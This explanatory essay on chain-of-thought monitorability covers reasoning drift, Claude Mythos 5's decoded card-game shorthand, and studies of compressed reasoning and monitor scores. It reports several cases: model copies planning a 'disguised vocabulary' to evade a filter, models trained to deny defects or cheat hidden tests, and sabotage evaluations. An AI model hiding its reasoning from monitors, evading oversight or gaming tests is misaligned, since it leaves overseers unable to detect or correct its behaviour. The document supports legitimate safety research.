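Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist have argued about what these cases imply for other models. Schoen holds that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the language of a model's reasoning drift unless the developer acts to prevent it. As evidence, Schoen cites three unrelated developers' models: o3's shifting vocabulary, Meta's gibberish and the mixed languages of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Schoen suspects that when a model reasons in polished English, its developer has put training pressure on the reasoning text. Anthropic's Claude models have very readable reasoning, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it used to train directly on their chains of thought.

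According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the exception. Models such as DeepSeek's, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Gemini reason in something much closer to ordinary English, although some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. A model that starts out with readable reasoning may keep it. Anthropic reports that, beginning with Claude 4.5, it stopped training directly on chains of thought, but it first fine-tuned the newer models on chains from older ones, and the newer models' reasoning stayed readable.

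1a3orn likewise thinks that the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning largely set its style. If so, GPT-5 might have o3's vocabulary because OpenAI trained it on o3's chains of thought, though this is a guess. 1a3orn at first suspected that the published examples of strange words were very rare, but withdrew this after another commenter pointed to the frequency figures.

Schoen replies that companies seldom disclose how they train their models, so a readable chain of thought from Gemini or Grok is no evidence for either side. nostalgebraist counters that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because strange chains count as support and readable ones can be attributed to undisclosed training pressure. nostalgebraist adds that the only publicly known intervention on o3's chains seems to have made them less readable. Schoen answers that fine-tuning on example chains is a different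 kind of pressure from rewarding chains that sound pleasant.

Both objections are fair, so finished models provide little evidence, and controlled training is more informative. Sullivan and Koller put no pressure on the chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and those of Llama and Gemma drifted while Qwen's did not. Drift can therefore occur when nobody prevents it, but at least in small models it depends on the starting point and the task, so the evidence does not show that it is the default for all models.

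### Accidental pressure on the reasoning

Developers can also apply training pressure to the reasoning text by mistake. OpenAI found that, during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, the language models that graded attempts could read the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood staff saw in draft. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all the attempts in training or only of those in one part of it.

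OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Access to the chains did not measurably change the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.

Redwood Research thinks this removes about 80% of the concern, but describes a harm that both checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The grader would then penalize 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. That is too few to change the average grade, but in a very large training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes. Redwood estimates around a 3% chance that the grading suppressed worrying statements.

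Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the chains of thought of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, all newer than Claude 4.5, to graders in 8% of training episodes. Their readable reasoning is therefore not clean evidence of how models reason without pressure from graders. Redwood thinks two other influences may well matter more than accidental grading. Models trained on the output of earlier models can inherit their habits, and rewards for a well-written answer can change the style of the reasoning before it. Either influence could keep the reasoning readable even if it was never graded.

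## Invented notation in the reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude models used to be the standard example of readable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose's comparison of 14 models, found their reasoning notably more legible than that of DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's QwQ. But in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described some reasoning so full of symbols and private abbreviations that it looks like code. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, and Mythos 5 is a less restricted version for selected partners. Nearly all the tests of the model's reasoning used Mythos 5.

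### What Anthropic found in training

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning to see how it behaved. Software built on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, summarised the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

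The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible in a few types of training task when it worked for a long time. It began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emoji, then usually returned to ordinary language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started these puzzles in understandable language, but in most long episodes its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic found little sign of deception in the transcripts and no clear evidence of unexpected goals.

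The training review doesn't report what share of the transcripts was illegible. Its method was not designed to measure this, because fluent English summaries hide how hard the originals were to read. Relying on summaries also weakens the reassurance about deception, because if the summarising model misread some shorthand, the researchers would have seen a plausible but wrong account unless they opened the transcript.

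The return to ordinary language is consistent with outcome-based training, since a tool call has to be valid and a reply has to make sense to its reader. Graders also accidentally saw this model's reasoning in a small fraction of episodes, but this evidently did not keep the card-game reasoning readable.

### Decoding the card game

Anthropic printed one passage from the card puzzle and called it an extreme example. Anthropic doesn't name the game, but the moves match FreeCell, a form of solitaire. In FreeCell, the player builds columns downwards in alternating colours, so a red 9 can go on a black 10. The player can move a card that is in the way to a "free cell", which holds one card. FreeCell normally has four free cells, but the puzzle appears to have three.

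The model joins nearly all its words with hyphens. It calls the columns t1, t2 and so on, and "dig" means removing cards from a column to reach the ones beneath. A card that is "celled" is parked in a free cell. Near the end of the passage, the model works through a sequence of moves:

| Fragment | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| (1)-{6♠}+2 | The 6♠ is in a free cell, and two cells are empty. |
| (2)-+9♥-(t1-dig):-{6♠ 9♥}+1 | Digging into column 1 puts the 9♥ in a cell, which leaves one empty. |
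| (3)-+4♣-(t2-dig):-{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | Digging into column 2 puts the 4♣ in the last cell. |
| 9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell | In column 6, the 9♦ and 8♠ can go onto the 10♣ without using a cell. |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The 8♥ needs a cell, but none is empty. |
| 8♥-alternative-seat-pre-chunk:-NONE | The 8♥ has nowhere else to go until the "chunk" has moved. |

The "chunk" is a run of cards that the model is trying to move onto the K♣. A run on a black king has to start with a red queen, and other fragments suggest that this one ends with the 9♠. It would then have four cards (queen, jack, 10 and 9), and "cap-4" elsewhere in the passage may refer to this. Once the run has moved, the 8♥ can go on the 9♠. But moving a run one card at a time requires empty cells, and the cells are full. The model marks the deadlock with skull emoji and "verdammt" (German for "damn").

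Three details support this reading. The counts "+2", "+1" and "FULL" are consistent if there are three cells, and every move of one named card onto another follows the alternating-colour rule. The model also writes that it can move only one card at a time when the cells are full, as in FreeCell.

The arrows are less consistent. A single arrow (→) means "move to", but the double arrow pointing left (⟸) means something like "because" and can introduce either a precondition or a goal. In "K♣→t2-⟸-t2-dug", the king can move to column 2 because the model has already cleared it, so the event on the right comes first. In "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig-⟸-needed-for-5♣", the model sets the 9♥ aside so that it can use the 5♣ afterwards, so the event on the right comes later. A reader has to know the game to work out the order.

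Other parts are unclear. The model writes that the 2♣ "drains-only-at-crack". "Drains" means that a card leaves its cell, but the passage doesn't define "crack". A "rotator" may be a cell that several cards use in turn, and "F-F-F-F-F" could stand for "full" or "fail", or express frustration. The labels (ii) and (iv) refer to a list that comes before the excerpt.

The passage also doesn't show the layout of the cards, so a reader can translate a move but not check it. For example, the fragment about the 9♦ and 8♠ would read the same whichever card was on top. If the 8♠ is on top, it needs a temporary place while the 9♦ moves, and there is no empty cell, so the tick would be a mistake. If the 9♦ is on top, it can go first and the 8♠ can follow, so the move works.

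A post on the forum LessWrong went through the passage in a similar way. According to *Fable 5解题解到破防，一句“啊啊啊”刷屏了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the post's author also gave the text to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model with a different tokeniser. Without hints, Haiku reconstructed almost all of the reasoning. The author concluded that the original model's reasoning is becoming denser English mixed with game notation, not an undecipherable new language. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, also leans towards calling it compression rather than language.

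The passage supports this conclusion, since its vocabulary is mostly English words, card symbols and standard marks. The Haiku test is weaker evidence, because Haiku is another Claude model and may share some of Mythos 5's habits, and because nobody can check the details of Haiku's account without the layout. Decoding one passage also doesn't show that the rest of the illegible reasoning is equally easy to decode.

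### The released model

Anthropic describes the finished model's reasoning in much milder terms, as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. It is usually full of jargon or written like a telegram, and in rare cases it is almost completely illegible. Some people who tried the model before its release also complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow.

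This description rests partly on an automated audit. In about 2,900 sessions per model, one model ran Mythos 5 and three earlier Claude models through simulated scenarios, and another scored their behaviour. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible thinking than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. Its score for unfaithful thinking, where the reasoning would mislead a reader about the model's output, was similar to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The scenarios are mostly unusual and difficult, so the scores are useful for comparing the models but don't show how often illegible reasoning occurs in ordinary use.

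In an example from the audit that is far easier to read than the card game, the model was checking whether someone had tampered with its experiment files and wrote "the .bak证明 original dead=7". The Chinese word means "prove", so the backup file proves that the original list had seven dead features. Just before this, the model had found a count of 23 in a log, written "Hmm. Whatever", and moved on. That dismissal of a discrepancy, written in plain English, matters more than the Chinese word.

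Anthropic also reports an incident in which models planned to change their wording to avoid detection. During internal use, several copies of Mythos 5 that were solving mathematics problems accidentally ended up in the same working directory and shut down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use a "disguised vocabulary". Concealment is one of the six causes 1a3orn proposed for strange reasoning, and the incident shows that a model can attempt it. But it happened once, in a faulty setup, and Anthropic could read the plan. It is not evidence that the card-game notation was meant to conceal anything.

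Anthropic also tested monitorability, with mixed results. One test used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods. A judge found a known method in Mythos 5's reasoning about as often as in that of other recent Claude models. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain keyword, 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. A model that can control its reasoning this well may more easily leave out something a monitor needs.

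In sabotage tests, the institute found that Mythos 5 was better than both earlier models at completing harmful side tasks undetected, while Anthropic found it worse at this than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks and monitors. It concludes that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, and about as easy as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. These tests mostly concern what the model leaves out of its reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether a monitor could follow the card-game notation.

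It is less clear whether later models write this way. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, doesn't mention hard-to-read reasoning, although the summary for Mythos 5 did. The table of contents also has no separate section on monitorability. This may mean that Opus 5's reasoning was less of a concern, but the omission doesn't establish that. A comment under *the slogan strikes again*, a LessWrong post about Mythos, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also compresses its reasoning.

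### The July 2026 screenshots

Fable 5 was unavailable for most of its first month. According to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The next day, a post about the model's reasoning spread widely on Reddit.

The user who posted the output had given Fable 5 a very hard problem from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the model had reached its thinking limit. On an easier problem, the web interface showed a long stretch of what looked like raw reasoning instead of an answer. The text mixed English with mathematical symbols, variable names and exclamations such as "GRRR", "GAAAH", "PHEW" and "DATA DATA DATA. GO." The user called it a leak because Claude's interface normally shows at most a tidied summary of the reasoning.

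*Fable5内心“小作文”曝光，这次真不做人了* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 爱范儿, found that the outbursts in the screenshots occurred where the reasoning changed direction. The problem limited how many paths could use the same stretch at once. "GRRR" came after the model found that a choice could affect stretches it had already dealt with, so its rule for counting them didn't work. It then wrote "RESOLUTION" and changed the rule. Later it switched from theorising to testing, with a plan to write a simple program and compare the results with those of a slow program that was certain to be correct. It marked this switch with "GAAAH. Data first!!" and "DATA DATA DATA. GO." "PHEW" followed an intermediate result that seemed to hold, but the model soon found a possible exception.

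爱范儿 suggests that the outbursts mark stages of the reasoning rather than express emotion. The model could have learned this from people, who write similar things in rough notes. This is a sensible reading of where the words occur, but nobody has tested whether the model would do worse without them.

The wording of one line is uncertain. 机器之心 quotes it as "I'M DROWNING — EMPIRICS!!!", while 爱范儿 has "I'M DROWNING IN EMPIRICS!!" The first version means that the model is stuck on theory and turns to tests, and the second that it has too many test results.

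Anthropic had not commented on the post when 机器之心 published its article on 3 July, and 爱范儿 called it a suspected leak. Like the reasoning Anthropic had already described, the text contains dense notation and expressions of frustration during a long problem, and 机器之心 thinks it is probably the same behaviour on a different task. The resemblance makes the screenshots more plausible, but someone faking a leak could have copied the style of the card-game passage, which Anthropic had published more than three weeks earlier. The screenshots also come from a single user and don't show how often Fable 5 reasons like this.

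### Does the notation make the model better?

Neither the training review nor the monitorability tests compare the model's results with and without the notation. *the slogan strikes again* argues that the notation helps explain why Mythos is so strong, though it describes this claim as an instinct. According to the post, the model worked out which objects and moves mattered in the card game, invented a language for them, and then played much more efficiently than it could have in English. The post compares this to mathematics, where a single concept such as a "group" replaces many separate descriptions.

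The notation could plausibly help the model. The expression {6♠ 9♥ 4♣} lists the contents of all the cells in one place, so the model doesn't have to search earlier text for them. In Hu and colleagues' brick problems, marks that kept items separate and in order also seemed to help. But "cells: 6♠, 9♥, 4♣" would record the same information in a form that is easier to read, so the benefit may come from writing down the state of the game after each move, whatever the notation.

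Mythos 5 is a strong model and its reasoning is hard to read, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. More reinforcement learning could both make a model better at solving problems and let its language drift, in which case the notation would be a by-product. Comparing Mythos 5 with earlier Claude models can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways.

Anthropic reports leading results for Mythos 5 in programming, reasoning, vision and the life sciences, but found the extreme notation in only a few training environments. On the mathematics and physics problems, the judge could recognise the model's methods about as often as before, so the model's strength on those problems does not seem to depend on reasoning that nobody can follow.

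Comparing readable and unreadable attempts by the same model would also be misleading, because the notation appears when the model has to reason for a long time. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy puzzles in plain English and 40% of hard puzzles using the notation. The notation would look harmful even if the model could solve only 30% of the hard puzzles in plain English.

The comparison therefore has to use the same model on the same puzzles. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist suggests sampling several attempts and rejecting those a judge finds illegible. The remaining attempts show what the model can do when it has to stay readable. This could still make plain writing look more effective than it is if the model stays readable mainly when an attempt is going well. Another option would be to stop the model partway through a puzzle, rewrite its notes in ordinary English without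 adding or correcting anything, and let it continue in English. Mythos 5 may not be used to reading such notes, so it would need some training on them first.

Either experiment would need to be run with both a tight and a generous length limit. If plain English did worse only under the tight limit, the notation would only be saving tokens. If plain English also did worse under the generous limit, that would be evidence that the notation improves the reasoning itself.

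*the slogan strikes again* suggests that the model learned to compress because training limited the length of its reasoning. The missing verbs and articles in the card-game passage fit this explanation, but the rows of skulls and the long scream at the end do not, because they use tokens without adding information about the game. Text that looks shorter also doesn't always use fewer tokens, as with DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations. Anthropic could test whether the notation saves tokens by comparing the passage's token count with that of a plain English version.

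## What an observer loses when reasoning is compressed

Mythos 5's notation is hard to read whether or not a length limit produced it. But a length limit can make reasoning harder to follow even when every remaining word is plain English, because the model may leave out steps the reader needed. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then tried to restore what the reader had lost while keeping most of the reduction in length.

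### Training a model to write less

They trained the model on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with a reward that penalises length only on questions the model finds easy. The model answers each question eight times. If any answer is wrong, each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0, whatever their length. If all eight are correct, a response longer than the median loses

(ℓ − ℓ_med) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_med)

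where ℓ is its length, ℓ_med the median length and ℓ_max the length of the longest response. Suppose the median is 500 tokens and the longest response has 900. A response of 700 tokens loses half its reward. The longest loses all of it, so it earns no more than a wrong answer would.

After 200 training steps, the median chain of thought on GPQA questions had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated chains from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, the two properties that Emmons and colleagues proposed scoring. The overall rating is the square root of their product, so a chain that is perfectly legible (4) but omits some of the reasoning (3) gets about 3.46.

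| Test | Rating before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The ratings fell by 2% to 8%. They are a judge's opinion of the text, so they don't measure how much less often an observer would correctly predict the model's behavior.

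Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on task performance as slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for AIME, where the model got 46 fewer answers right out of 240. The length penalty applied only to science questions that the model always answered correctly, but the model also wrote less on hard mathematics problems, where it evidently needed the steps.

In one AIME problem, the model had to count the solutions of an equation within an interval. In its compressed chain, it counted ten solutions for each of 13 cases, although one case has only nine, so it answered 150 instead of 149. A reader can find this mistake because the count of ten is written in the chain. The chain lacks a check of that one case, which would have helped the model as much as the reader.

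A compressed chain can also leave a reader unable to tell whether the model rejected the other options for good reasons or hardly considered them. On an MMLU-Pro question about neural networks, the compressed chain included a remark that many of the ten options were false and ended with H, the correct answer. A longer chain, produced after the recovery training described below, also ended with H but contained a verdict on every option and reasons for several.

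### Mutual information between reasoning and output

To recover the lost content, Anwar and colleagues rewarded chains for their mutual information with the output. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a chain Z and an output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

where H is the conditional entropy that Zhao and colleagues used to study predictable phrases. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has seen only the prompt, and the second is what remains after reading the chain.

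Suppose a model approves a refund half the time and refuses it half the time on the same prompt. Before reading the chain, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the chain always contains the deciding reason, no uncertainty remains after reading it, so the mutual information between the chain and the decision is 1 bit. If every chain consists of "I should consider this carefully", the observer learns nothing about the decision, and the mutual information is zero. If the chain lets the observer predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

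In training, the model itself plays the observer. It writes several chains and outputs for one prompt, and a program calculates how probable each output would be after each of the chains. The reward for chain i and its output is

r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, zᵢ) − log (average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all the chains)]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the output is the single token "approve". It has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and one similar chain, and 0.1 after two chains that lead to a refusal. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four chains were equally vague, every probability would be 0.5 and the reward would be zero.

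A high reward doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the chain of thought. If the model wrote "blue" before every approval and "green" before every refusal, those words would carry the full bit of information about its decision. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper on the same approach, therefore treats mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

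To discourage such codes, Anwar and colleagues penalised changes in what the model outputs after a given chain. A word that used to lead to one decision can't start leading to another without incurring the penalty. This protects whatever meanings words already have. If a model's vocabulary had drifted beforehand, as o3's did, the penalty would tend to preserve the private meanings along with the ordinary ones.

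The reward also gives no credit for reasoning that explains an answer the model was certain to give. If a model always answers 31 to the egg problem, no chain of reasoning can reduce the uncertainty about that number, so even a perfect derivation gets no reward for explaining it.

### What the reward restored

Anwar and colleagues wanted to improve the worst chains as well as the average, so within each group they gave a chain no extra credit for being more informative than the 75th percentile. The table shows the results when they started from the most compressed model and allowed its outputs to change by the larger of two amounts.

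| Test | Lost rating recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy, compressed → recovered | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 80% | 44.3% → 46.6% | 50.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 75.5% → 76.7% | 78.6% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24% | 73% | 58.8% → 64.2% | 77.9% |

The main drawback was longer reasoning. The median chain on GPQA questions grew from 230 tokens to 311, still less than half the original. Accuracy rose on all three tests but remained below its original level, by almost 14 points on AIME. The recovery was also weakest on AIME, where compression had reduced accuracy the most.

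The recovered model's rating on GPQA is 3.465, slightly below the 3.480 given elsewhere for the compressed model. The two figures apparently come from different rounds of scoring, so comparing them directly could mislead. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated saved chains from both models, the recovered model scored 0.18 points higher, and the gains were 0.19 with judges from Anthropic and Google.

The penalty on changed outputs was essential. Without it, chains on GPQA were nearly four times as long, averaging 1,931 tokens instead of 515, but they were worse for both the task and the reader, with accuracy falling to 27.4% and the rating to 3.25.

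### A score for monitors

A monitor is a person or model that tries to detect some property of another model's behaviour, and its success gives a more direct measure than a judge's rating. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score it by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of transcripts with misbehavior that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of transcripts without it that the monitor clears. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and a monitor flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the other 900. Its rates are 0.8 and 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the transcripts but would score zero. One that flipped a coin would score 0.25.

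Unlike the product, ordinary accuracy changes with how often the misbehaviour occurs, even if the monitor is equally good at recognising it. This makes the product more useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test so that they know the right answers. In the first, they change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, they set problems that have only a few possible methods, like the problems Anthropic used for Mythos 5, and look for one of those methods in the chain. In the third, they create situations where the result reveals the behaviour, such as a programming task that nobody can complete honestly.

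The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, generally did better when the monitored models reasoned for longer. It also did much better when it read only the chain of thought than when it read only the model's actions and final answer. Given short chains or actions alone, it often missed the behaviour it was meant to detect.

Guan and colleagues point out that the score depends on the monitor as well as the chain of thought. Odd vocabulary would lower the score only if it kept the monitor from finding something relevant.

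### Longer reasoning and longer text

Guan and colleagues lengthened the chains by raising the models' reasoning effort, so the models reasoned more as well as wrote more. The result therefore doesn't show that extra words alone would help. Anwar and colleagues separated the two by rewarding some models in training for every token in the chain and comparing them with models trained to be informative.

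Two of the starting models had learned to conceal misconduct. One denied product defects to customers, and the other wrote programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. For the three sets of harmful requests (the last three rows), a monitor read the beginning of each reasoning chain and predicted whether the rest of the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's true positive and true negative rates, so guessing would give 50%.

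| Test and measure (average tokens) | Before | Mutual-information reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, deceptions caught | 39.5% (124) | 93.1% (122) | 38.8% (374) |
| Programming, cheating caught | 1.4% (53) | 37.4% (237) | 3.9% (233) |
| HarmBench, balanced accuracy | 63.8% (482) | 74.6% (429) | 58.6% (499) |
| StrongREJECT, balanced accuracy | 68.1% (487) | 73.4% (461) | 64.7% (500) |
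| SORRY-Bench, balanced accuracy | 64.5% (484) | 69.8% (476) | 61.4% (500) |

In customer service, the monitor caught more than twice as many deceptions when the chains were more informative but the same length as the originals. Tripling the length did not improve detection. On the harmful requests, the more informative chains were slightly shorter than the originals, and the longer chains were harder to monitor.

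The training also made the models misbehave less often. The share of defect cases in which the customer-service model denied the problem fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and cheating on the programming tasks fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. The remaining cases may have been easier to catch than the ones that disappeared. The customer-service figure for the length reward leaves out more than a quarter of the responses, which ran too long or never finished.

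Guan and colleagues' score multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate. For the programming result, it rose from 0.014 before training to 0.36 (0.374 × 0.961) after training. That is a large improvement, but it isn't far above the 0.25 that a coin flip would score, and the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

In the compression experiment, by contrast, a plain reward for length was competitive with the mutual-information reward. This makes sense if the compressed model had stopped writing some of its steps, because rewarding length would bring them back. When training had removed the revealing information for another reason, rewarding length mostly produced more text without it.

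*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that longer training contexts could reduce the gains in monitorability from reinforcement learning, even when they improved performance. Harder tasks were also consistently less monitorable, although models usually write more on them.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A small model that reasons at length can often match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation in total. They call the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

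Suppose a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with 300 tokens of reasoning each, and a smaller model also solves 70% but needs 3,000. If each of the smaller model's tokens costs a fifth as much, its reasoning costs twice as much per problem. But the monitor gets ten times as much text, and that text probably includes more of the work because the smaller model can do less in a single pass.

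The trade works only where a smaller model can match the large one by reasoning for longer. On the hardest problems it may not be able to, however long it reasons, and these may be the problems for which a developer most wants the large model. The extra waiting time could also rule out the trade for some uses.

Another option is to let the model reason briefly and ask it questions afterwards. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability improved substantially in many of their tests when they gave the monitor the model's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. This follow-up reasoning is not a record of the original, and the model could rationalise what it did. But monitorability is scored by whether the monitor reaches the right conclusion, so an answer that only sounded plausible wouldn't raise the score.

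### Models that need fewer written steps

Chains can also become less informative without compression training, since a more capable model may have less need to write anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this indirectly by measuring how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and its controllability, meaning how well it follows instructions about what its chain may contain.

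Among base models, which have not yet had any later training, those with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without written steps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model might reach 3. Much human writing states a result without showing the steps, so a model that predicts such text well may have had to learn to do some of those steps internally.

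draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this relationship and finds a strong correlation. The post asks other developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of task the finished models can do without written steps, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, chains could become less necessary without any developer rewarding brevity, because lower perplexity is what pretraining aims for.

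Some changes in architecture have the same effect. One example is recurrent depth, in which a model loops through its internal layers. The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model does this. By Goyal and colleagues' way of counting, a model that doubled its effective depth this way would need half as many written tokens to perform the same number of sequential operations.

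Looping doesn't by itself remove the written reasoning. Sebastian Raschka notes that it adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could also need fewer written steps. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the November study, as saying that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra still has to write out most of a long calculation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reports that Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The perplexity result may be one such reason.

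OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make chains of thought more controllable. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the frontier models of 2025. They measured whether a monitor succeeded, while the later study measured whether a model could change its chain of thought when told to.

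OpenAI warns that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write a full solution, as current models do with the egg problem. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when instructed to.

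Length can also distort the measure of controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its chain of thought. After compression, GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose from 3.2% to 9.1%, partly because a shorter chain has fewer chances to break an instruction. Adjusted for length, the rate after compression was 6.1%. The mutual-information training didn't lower it.

Direct tests of newer models, like the proxies, suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. In its pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute has tracked several properties that make models monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The trend covers much more than the length of the reasoning, so it can't show how much compression contributes.

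### Can a short chain be faithful?

A short chain of reasoning can include everything that matters, as the shorthand for the egg problem does. The chains in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases almost never mentioned the patient's sex, although it had influenced some of the diagnoses. A reader would not have learned of that influence from more text of the same kind.

Anwar and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared their compressed model with the same model before compression. They cut its chains at successive points and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. On GPQA-Diamond, 41.9% of chains contained at least one such passage before compression, and 37.4% did afterwards. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the two ranges overlap widely. Compression shortened the average chain from 71 sentences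 to 24, with little measurable change in how often the chain influenced the answer.

The test measures only one part of faithfulness. It can detect whether a passage affects the answer, but not whether the chain omits another influence. The results also show that a longer chain isn't necessarily more faithful by this measure, since more than half of the original, longer chains contained no passage that passed the test.

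There is still good reason to expect compression to hurt monitoring. Training keeps the parts of a chain that help produce a rewarded output, but a monitor may need different information, as Anwar and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is writing a program and notes that the user probably wouldn't approve of a shortcut it is about to take. That remark would matter to a monitor, but it doesn't help the program pass its tests, so a length penalty would tend to remove it while keeping the technical steps.

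The ratings for coverage can't detect this kind of loss reliably, because they measure whether the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. Guan and colleagues' tests could detect it, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) released most of their datasets and the code for the score. Researchers could run GPT-OSS-120B on them before compression, after 100 steps and after 200, with the same monitor each time. If the score fell mainly where the telling fact was unnecessary for the answer, compression would be removing what only the monitor needed. A similar fall on the problems with few known methods would suggest that the model was also leaving out parts of the solution.
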